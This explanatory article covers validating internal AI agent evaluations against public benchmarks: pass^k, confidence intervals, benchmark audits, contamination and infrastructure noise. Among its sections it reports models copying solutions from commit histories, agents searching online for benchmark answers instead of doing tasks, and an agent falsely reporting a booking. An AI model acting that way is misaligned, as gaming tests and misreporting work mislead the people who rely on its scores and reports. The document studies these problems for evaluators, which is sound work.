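# Using public benchmarks to validate internal evaluation of AI agents before deployment

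## What does it mean to check an internal evaluation against a public benchmark?

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it take many steps, call tools and change things in its surroundings. For example, a system that looks up a shop order, checks the refund policy and sends the money back is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the policy is not. Organisations that build agents test them before release, largely on their own tasks. Such a test suite is an internal evaluation, and it is usually private and modelled on the product. A public benchmark is a published set of tasks with fixed grading rules, on which anyone can run an agent and compare its score with those of other agents.

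An internal evaluation can be wrong without anybody noticing. The team that built the agent often wrote the tasks too, and a high score may come from easy tasks or a faulty grader rather than a good agent. So teams look for an outside measurement to check their own against, and a well-known benchmark is the obvious candidate.

Official guidance on benchmark testing is still new. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a first draft for public comment through its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST intended the guidance for both developers and deployers of AI, and wrote that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective an evaluator may have.

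### The parts of an agent test

The terms used here largely follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task. Model outputs vary between attempts, so testers often run several trials of each task. A transcript is the complete record of a trial, with its messages, tool calls, and intermediate results.

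The final state is the condition of the agent's environment when the trial ends. It can differ from what the transcript suggests. A flight-booking agent may write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation, and a test that checks only the transcript would miss this.

A grader checks the transcript, the final state or both to determine whether the attempt succeeded. Code graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject good solutions that their author did not foresee. Anthropic describes a case in which its model Opus 4.5 failed a task because it found a loophole in an airline's policy, even though the loophole served the simulated customer better than the expected answer did. A second language model can grade less clearly defined qualities such as tone, though testers have to calibrate it against human judgement. Human experts set the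 standard for the other graders, but they are slow and fairly expensive.

Agent evaluations use two kinds of harness, which are easy to confuse. The agent harness (or scaffold) gives the model tools and instructions and runs the loop in which it acts, so it is part of what is being tested. The evaluation harness runs the tasks, records what happens and grades the results. A score reflects both the model and its agent harness, and changing the agent harness alone can change the score a lot. On one set of software-repair tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

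In a constructed example, an online shop has built a support agent that handles refunds and has written an internal suite of 300 tasks to test it. In one task, a customer complains that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent can verify the customer's identity, read the shop's policy, issue a refund and send a confirmation. Code then checks the final state (whether the ticket is closed and the right amount was refunded) and searches the transcript for the identity check. A language model judges whether the agent explained the decision clearly. The deployed version passes 252 tasks (84%), and a candidate to replace it passes 261 (87%). The shop wants to know whether it can trust these numbers enough to release the candidate.

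How to interpret a pass rate depends on what the suite is for. A capability test measures how much an agent can do, and it should start with a low pass rate, since a suite the agent already passes leaves no room to show improvement. A regression test checks that the agent still does what it did before, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. Once an agent has mastered a capability test, the team can keep running it as a regression test. The constructed refund suite still works as a capability test at 84%, but a drop to 84% on a regression suite would be cause for alarm.

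### Two public benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software bugs and requests from real projects. It is a subset of *SWE-bench*, a larger benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

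The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. When the agent has finished, the evaluation harness runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the problem is gone. The second set passed both before and after, so it shows whether the agent broke something else. Every test in both sets must pass. The agent's fix does not have to match the human one.

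For the Verified version, 93 software developers screened a large sample of the tasks for OpenAI and the benchmark's creators. Three developers reviewed each task, and it was removed if any of them raised a serious objection. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the 500 remaining tasks in under an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the original benchmark; leading models have since passed 80% on the Verified version.

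Running *SWE-bench Verified* involves choices about both the tasks and the setup. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. It gives the model a command line and editing tools, and limits how much text the model can process. It also cuts off internet access and deletes each project's later history, where the model could otherwise look up the human solution. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

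The second benchmark, *τ-bench* (or tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), is much closer to the constructed refund agent. It simulates customer service for a shop, with 115 tasks, and an airline, with 50. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. The policy allows only one, so the agent has to recognise this, calculate both amounts and act on the customer's preference.

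Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until only one final database could be correct. This makes grading simple. An attempt passes if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, here the two amounts. The wording of the conversation can vary. But as Yao and colleagues point out, an attempt can pass even if the agent broke policy. For example, an agent that issues a return without first asking the customer to confirm still produces the correct database. A shop that cares about confirmation would need another grader to check for it.

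Tau-bench now has several versions, so anyone who cites a score has to say which version it comes from. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom customer-service domain where the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide the customer's actions as well as take its own. Agents did markedly worse there than when they worked without a user. *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company that created the series, adds spoken conversations and a banking domain whose policies are spread across 698 documents. It also corrects tasks in the older domains.

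### One success, or success every time

An agent may pass a task today and fail it tomorrow, and there are two ways to score repeated trials. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k succeed. With one attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate, called pass@1.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k widens quickly as k grows. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, the chance of three successes in a row (pass^3) is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, about 42%. The chance of at least one success in three (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, about 98%. Pass@k may be the right figure for a programmer who can try several suggested fixes and keep the one that works. A customer waiting for a refund gets one attempt, and the next customer with the same problem expects the same treatment, so the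 example shop should care about pass^k.

To estimate these figures, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. With six successes in eight trials and k = 3, this gives 20/56, or 36%. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

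Because pass^k is averaged over tasks, it generally can't be calculated by raising a suite's overall success rate to the power k. If an agent always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, its success rate and its pass^3 are both 75%. An agent with that success rate would have a pass^3 of 42% only if it had the same 75% chance of passing every task. In the original tau-bench experiments, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, but it was about 25%, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. The constructed agent's 84% could likewise mean a pass^3 anywhere from 59% to 84%, and the shop has to repeat the trials to find out which.

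### How precise is one success rate?

The constructed suite contains 300 of the many refund requests the shop could have written as tasks. Another 300 of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. A confidence interval shows how much of this variation to expect. If p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. The current version has a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/300), or 2.1 percentage points, which gives an interval from 79.9% to 88.1%. The candidate's interval is 83.2% to 90.8%.

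The "95%" means that if the shop repeatedly drew fresh sets of 300 tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true success rate. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular interval contains the true rate.

The usual formula becomes less accurate as suites get smaller. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 tasks, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If an agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent's true success rate were certain to be 100%. The paper recommends methods including the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate θ within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of the observed rate. This margin is calculated from θ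 rather than the observed rate, so 20 passes out of 20 gives an interval from 84% to 100%. At 300 tasks the correction is slight, and the Wilson intervals are 79.4% to 87.7% for the current version and 82.7% to 90.3% for the candidate.

Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. A set of 300 tasks made by rewording each of 30 situations ten times carries less information than 300 independent tasks. The overlap of the two intervals also does not settle whether the candidate is better, because it ignores the fact that both versions attempted the same tasks. A paired comparison can take this into account.

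In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged researchers to report this kind of uncertainty routinely. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of them.

### Is it the right test?

Error bars reflect chance variation in which tasks were sampled, but they don't show whether refund tasks of this kind measure what the shop cares about. Much of the vocabulary psychologists use for that problem goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

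Concurrent validity is the degree to which a test agrees with another measure taken at about the same time. It matters when someone proposes one test as a substitute for another, such as a multiple-choice spelling test in place of dictation (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Predictive validity is the degree to which a test predicts a later outcome. An employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, Cronbach and Meehl wrote, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. For agents, *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) takes the later outcome to be performance in real deployment.

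Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is claimed to measure. It becomes a concern when no available measure of that quality is fully adequate. For example, handling refunds well includes getting the amount right, following the policy, resisting fraud and being polite, and no single column in the shop's records covers all of these. Evaluators therefore need several kinds of evidence, including whether the tasks cover the range of requests customers make.

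These questions also apply to public benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl had already warned that the criterion used to validate a test is sometimes no more valid than the test itself.

### Three meanings of "validation"

A team that says it has validated its internal evaluation against a public benchmark may mean that its evaluation harness works. To check this, the team runs an agent with a published score on the benchmark through its own harness and sees whether the two scores are close. In the constructed example, such a run could expose a database that does not reset between trials, or a time limit that cuts conversations short. The run does not use the 300 refund tasks, so it cannot show whether they are any good.

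The team may instead mean that its internal test ranks agents in the same order as an accepted test. Checking this claim, called concurrent validity, requires running several agents on both tests. The usual summary is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similar the two rankings are. The hypothetical shop could run a range of agents on its own suite and on tau-bench's retail tasks. Comparing only its current agent and the candidate would not be enough, because even unrelated tests would rank two agents in the same order half the time.

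The shop most wants its internal test to predict how an agent will behave after release. Checking this requires live-service records for versions that scored differently on the suite, such as how often staff had to reverse a refund or how many customers came back with the same complaint. No public benchmark contains those records. Neither a working test harness nor agreement with tau-bench's rankings can replace them, because a harness can run badly chosen tasks without errors, and both suites can omit the frauds that this particular shop attracts. The candidate has no live record yet, so the shop has to rely on records from versions it released earlier.

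## When is a public benchmark sound enough to serve as a reference point?

An organisation that checks its internal evaluation against a public benchmark relies on the benchmark's tasks and graders, which can also be faulty. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the best-known coding benchmarks and afterwards recommended neither. If the hypothetical shop's refund suite disagreed with a faulty benchmark, the shop could easily change the suite to match, even if the suite was the better test.

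### From ability to score

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions without which a benchmark score means little. Task validity means that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the grader should pass an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. A task can fail the first condition by being impossible or containing a shortcut, and a grader can fail the second by rejecting correct work or accepting incomplete work.

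Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from these conditions. Ten of its items concern the tasks. For example, the environment must reset between runs, the agent must not have access to the answers, and somebody must have verified that each task has a solution. The items on grading depend on the method. If code searches the agent's reply for specific text, an agent should not be able to pass by listing every possible answer. If a language model does the grading, the benchmark's makers should have evidence that it agrees with human graders. Thirteen more items cover reporting, such as whether the makers guard against contamination (tasks or answers in a model's training data) and whether they publish the score of a trivial agent.

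Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the faults. Seven benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with reporting, and some of the errors were very large.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can reach and alter the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
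| tau-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary too few properties of the input | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one leading agent |
| WebArena (website tasks) | Loose text matching and a language-model grader that accepts empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |

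The tau-bench fault matters most to the constructed shop. Some tau-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that sends empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Repeating the trials would not expose the fault, because doing nothing has the same effect every time and the empty-reply agent's pass^8 would also be 38%. The retail tasks are the closest match to refund handling, and only 6% of them (about seven of 115) have this problem. Zhu and colleagues examined the original tau-bench, and their figures may not hold for its later versions.

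SWE-bench Verified got full marks on all ten task items. The assessors reasoned that every task had a solution because each came from a real issue with an accepted fix. They were right about that, but an agent still might not be able to tell from the issue text what the tests would check.

### Tests that reject correct work

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It covers the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

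In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description had left out. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but its description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had assorted other faults.

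The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which a model had often failed. The 82 faulty tasks it found are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Auditing tasks that a model often fails is likely to find tests that are too strict but miss tests that are too lenient. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

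Benchmarks outside coding also have this problem. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) cites an audit of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. The audit found that about one in six runs marked as failures had actually succeeded.

### Answers in the training data

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

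OpenAI then looked for contamination across the whole benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and reference fix, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what a model had memorized, and could change its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task appeared in each answer. Where the evidence of contamination looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself.

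For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI didn't publish a rate, so readers can't tell how much this raised each model's score. This is a problem for anyone using the benchmark as a reference point, because contamination that differs between models can change their ranking as well as their scores.

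OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It also called for more privately written tasks and recommended protecting public ones with passwords and canary strings, which are unique marker texts that let developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. But private methods and data are harder for others to scrutinise, as Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from the AI platform Hugging Face. Outsiders could not have found the `get_annotation` fault if they had been unable to read the benchmark. Under the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, makers publish the tasks and the evaluation harness but also guard against contamination, for example by keeping a private test set and updating the tasks over time.

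### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as the replacement. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation. The best models' pass rate on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited these tasks too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

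This audit began with an automated filter, which checked the instructions, tests and records of model attempts for every task in the public set and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task repeatedly, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers reviewed every flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the analysis from the first review, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30%.

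Its reviewers sorted the faults into four types:

- tests that enforce details the prompt never specified;
- prompts that omit requirements which the hidden tests enforce;
- tests that cover too little, so incomplete fixes pass;
- prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour.

The two reviews differed most on tests that cover too little. Engineers marked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the counts leave out any faults the filter missed.

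OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the source of the tasks. Programmers write issues and pull requests for each other, often after long discussion, and they write tests to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. Haste may add to the problem. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for another coding benchmark, describes growing pressure to ship tasks quickly, often before anyone has tried to break the grading.

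OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings for a different reason: some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories instead of solving the tasks.

Transcripts can often reveal this kind of shortcut, while a final score can't. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Language models helped inspect the logs, which showed that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of doing the task.

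### What does an 80.3% pass rate mean if 30% of the tasks are broken?

If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least 10.3 points from broken tasks, which means it passed at least a third of them. It may have guessed or remembered a detail that the prompt left out, or a weak test may have accepted an incomplete fix.

A score of 80.3% is also compatible with a success rate anywhere from 72% to 100% on the sound tasks. If the model passed every broken task, the other 50.3 points came from the sound 70% of the benchmark, a success rate of 72%. If it passed only about a third of the broken tasks, it passed every sound one.

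At least 27 of the 57 points that the best models gained in eight months must have come from sound tasks, because broken tasks can account for at most 30. Copied or remembered solutions may explain part of that gain, and this arithmetic cannot separate them from real ability. A developer could reasonably say that models improved a lot on this benchmark, but not that the best one can do 80% of such programming work or that it is better than a rival that scored 77%.

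### How faulty tasks can reverse two agents' order

In the constructed example, the shop is choosing between two models for its refund agent and runs both on a public benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 of which are faulty.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the 80 sound tasks | 64 (80%) | 60 (75%) |
| Passes on the 20 faulty tasks | 2 (10%) | 8 (40%) |
| Score on all 100 tasks | 66% | 68% |

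Faulty tasks can change which of two models scores higher on a benchmark. Suppose Model A leads Model B by 5 points on the sound tasks but trails by 30 on the faulty ones, perhaps because Model B saw some of the answers in training. A model's score is (1 − f)s + fb, where f is the share of faulty tasks, s is the model's success rate on sound tasks and b is its pass rate on faulty ones. Model B therefore gets the higher score when 30f exceeds 5(1 − f), which happens when more than one task in seven (about 14%) is faulty. OpenAI's figures for the share of faulty tasks in both coding benchmarks are above that.

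If both models passed the same share of the faulty tasks, Model A's lead would only shrink from 5 points to 4. The reversal depends on faults that favour one model, and there is some evidence that real faults do. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified. They looked for relevant code that the existing tests did not exercise, and created plausible but wrong fixes to see which would pass. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' previously passing fixes. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth.

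Dong and colleagues used the same stronger tests to examine the leaderboard of September 2026. The tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's fixes, a wider spread than chance would produce. Correcting the scores for these rejections reversed the order of 8 of 18 pairs of neighbouring agents, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. The neighbours' scores were so close that almost any change would reorder them, so the corrected order of neighbours is no more trustworthy than the original. The stronger tests may also reject some correct fixes, although Dong and colleagues treated the tests' results as correct.

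### When the best agents are too close to rank

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best agents. In September 2024 the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points, and Dong and colleagues could divide them into three statistically distinct groups. Two years later the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single group, with no statistically significant difference between any of the 45 pairs. The test could usually detect a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between agents ranked next to each other was 1.4.

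Dong and colleagues argue that much of benchmark saturation comes from pass/fail grading, which discards information, although the usual response is to make a harder benchmark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests, and contest scores divide its top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant, all ten models tied, even though nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. Grading against the contest winner separated the newest models again but gave 89% of the older ones a score of zero.

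One recommendation is to use graded scores with room above the human reference. This works for contests and running times, where a higher score or a faster program is better. It helps less with refunds, which are mostly right or wrong. In a sample of 20 τ²-Bench tasks, Dong and colleagues found none whose grader measured anything that could serve as a finer score. A shop that uses such a benchmark has to rely on more tasks and more trials, and should treat near-ties as ties.

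### Conditions for use

Guidance for benchmark makers now addresses many of these failures. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) sets out four requirements. Tasks should have real business value, experts in the field should write or specify them, their difficulty should suit the best current agents, and the results should show where an agent went wrong as well as its average score. The last requirement would help the constructed shop see whether a disagreement between its own suite and a benchmark came from identity checks, refund amounts or something else.

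The shop should first find out whether anyone has audited the tasks, including those that agents usually pass. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, accepted only 26 of the roughly 400 proposed tasks that passed automated checks, and three people had to approve each one. It also checked that an empty submission got the lowest score, told agents to maximise their scores in order to expose weak grading, and later audited every run for unfair failures and exploits. The shop can do a modest version of this itself, because Tau-bench's retail tasks are few enough to read in full and running an agent that does nothing takes few resources.

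The shop also needs a fixed version of the benchmark. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that developers published with their leading models, and found that only a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, task subset and harness as the developer's previous report. Benchmark papers often leave out the details needed to repeat a run. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) covers eight papers on agent benchmarks, none of which fully identified the software environment of its evaluation. This finding is preliminary because one person did the scoring in a single pass. The shop should record the version, task list and grader it used, and rerun every agent if any of them changes. Tasks that depend on live websites are a poor choice, as the broken OSWorld tasks show.

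A benchmark's best score must leave room for improvement, and the agents being compared must differ by more than the benchmark's error. OWE-Bench built in headroom by rejecting a task if a leading agent's average score got two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the maximum. With tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and a pass rate near 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, not counting any error from faulty tasks.

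A model can't have learned a benchmark's tasks if its training data ends before they became public, unless the tasks come from older public material, as SWE-bench's do. Otherwise, evaluators should look for a published contamination probe or a private test set. If they find neither, they should record the model's contamination status as unknown and give its score less weight.

Finally, a benchmark needs an expiry date. Tasks that suit today's best agents will be too easy for later ones, and public answers spread. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later, and its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than a year. For the constructed shop, six months would be a cautious limit, with an earlier review if an audit finds serious faults or the top scores bunch together. After that, the shop should recheck the benchmark before using it to judge another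 version of the refund agent.

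## Can reproducing a published score show that the test equipment works?

Trying to reproduce a published benchmark score can help a team check its evaluation harness, even if some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Faulty tasks shift the published and in-house scores in much the same direction, so a large gap between them suggests that the two parties ran the test differently. This is the narrowest use of a public benchmark and the most reliable, because it does not depend on whether the tasks resemble the team's own product.

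In 2026, engineers at Anthropic were setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a computer's command line, and found that their scores did not match the official leaderboard. They traced the mismatch to the way their system enforced memory limits. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the machines that ran them, and most of those errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

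### What has to match

Before comparing scores, the team has to copy the published set-up as closely as it can. Starting with the model and working outwards, it should match:

1. the exact model version, the company that hosts it, and the settings for reasoning effort, randomness (called temperature) and maximum output length;
2. the agent harness, including its version and the prompt it gives the model;
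3. the tools the agent can use, and whether it can reach the internet;
4. the limits on time and on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes;
5. the memory and processing power each task gets, and the point at which the system shuts a task down;
6. the list of tasks, including any that the publisher left out;
7. the version of the grader, and of any second model that judges answers or plays a customer;
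8. the number of attempts at each task, and the rule for turning them into one score.

Publishers rarely give all these details, so the team may have to ask for them or guess. It helps to know which ones affect scores the most.

Leaving out a few tasks usually changes a score little. Epoch AI leaves 16 tasks out of SWE-bench Verified, and it calculated that GPT-5 Mini would score 59.8% without them and 59.9% on the full set. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, as would happen if a model passed every other task and failed those 16.

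The agent harness matters far more. In an essay on why evaluators get different scores, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Even one evaluator's results may not be comparable over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It gave the new set-up a new version number and re-evaluated the main models.

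Prompts have a smaller effect on simple tests. One such test, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions, and four widely used software libraries each word the prompt differently. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with a single prompt varied about as much.

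The API that the harness uses to call the model can be a bigger problem. Most hosts accept requests in a common format that OpenAI introduced, which makes it easy to test many models with the same code, but the format does not support every model's features. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own API and the common one. A team testing a refund agent could easily mistake a gap of that size for a weak model.

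### The same model from different hosts

Anyone can download an open model and sell access to it, so several companies often serve a model under the same name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that developers' technical reports describe the model itself, not the services customers use, whose infrastructure and software vary by host.

*Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B. Their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, differed by as much as 12.5 points. Much of the gap came from "Turbo" versions, which run the model with less precise numbers. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 12.5 points is fewer than four problems. On a broader measure of quality, the services differed by 4.8 points.

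Some hosts lower a model's score without changing the model. Epoch AI compared hosts and found some that refused requests when traffic was heavy, returned empty or unfinished answers, or allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. Amazon's Bedrock service, when reached through an intermediary, did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so all three levels of effort performed the same. Epoch AI counted every such error as a wrong answer, which it normally avoids when it publishes scores, so the gaps between hosts partly reflect reliability. Hosts also did noticeably worse with a newer model than with an established one, which is a problem for a team that wants to test a model soon after its release.

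Moonshot AI acknowledged in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts and that users had no easy way to check this. It responded by publishing tests for other hosts. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists reference scores for a later model and the settings that produced them. For example, the AIME 2025 score is 98.4%, averaged over 32 attempts at temperature 1.0, with up to 98,304 tokens of output. A host that cuts answers off much earlier might not reach that score, even if it otherwise runs the model correctly.

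vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one attempt to match a Moonshot AI reference result. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for serving models, hoping to reproduce the near-perfect tool calling of Moonshot AI's own service. The recommended fix was to use newer versions of the model's chat template, the file that converts a conversation into the text the model receives. For the constructed shop, a fault in tool calling could mean that the agent decides correctly to give a refund and the payment never goes out.

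The simplest precaution is to reproduce the score on the developer's own service first, then change only the host and run the test again. Epoch AI notes that developers' services often have weaker data security guarantees than other hosts, which may rule them out for private tasks. A team can still run a public benchmark there.

### How much can memory change a score?

Evaluation harnesses usually run each coding task in a container, an isolated software environment with its own share of memory and processing power. One setting determines how much the container is guaranteed, and another sets the limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic's system used the amount that Terminal-Bench recommends for both, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard's provider allows such spikes.

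Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six levels of resources, keeping the model, agent harness and tasks the same.

| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to machine errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing memory to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Counting crashes would therefore have overstated how much they lowered the score. Above three times the recommended amount, success rose by almost 4 points while machine errors fell by only 1.6. The agents were now using the extra memory to solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or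 running demanding tests.

A resource limit can favour one model over another. In one statistical task, some models first install a standard set of data-science packages and exceed a tight memory limit before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed.

Memory had less effect on SWE-bench. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and scores rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. That threshold is a rule of thumb based largely on one company's tests of its own models. The engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they did not measure this.

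Information that an agent can look up during a test can affect its score more than what it remembers from training. Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor, which makes a coding tool, hid each project's later history and restricted internet access. A team with a properly sealed environment could therefore fail to reproduce a published score because the publisher's environment was faulty.

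### A published 70% against an in-house 64%

In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that its model passes 350 of a benchmark's 500 tasks (70%). The shop's team runs the same model on the same tasks and gets 320 passes (64%). The team wants to know whether the gap comes from chance or from a difference in setup.

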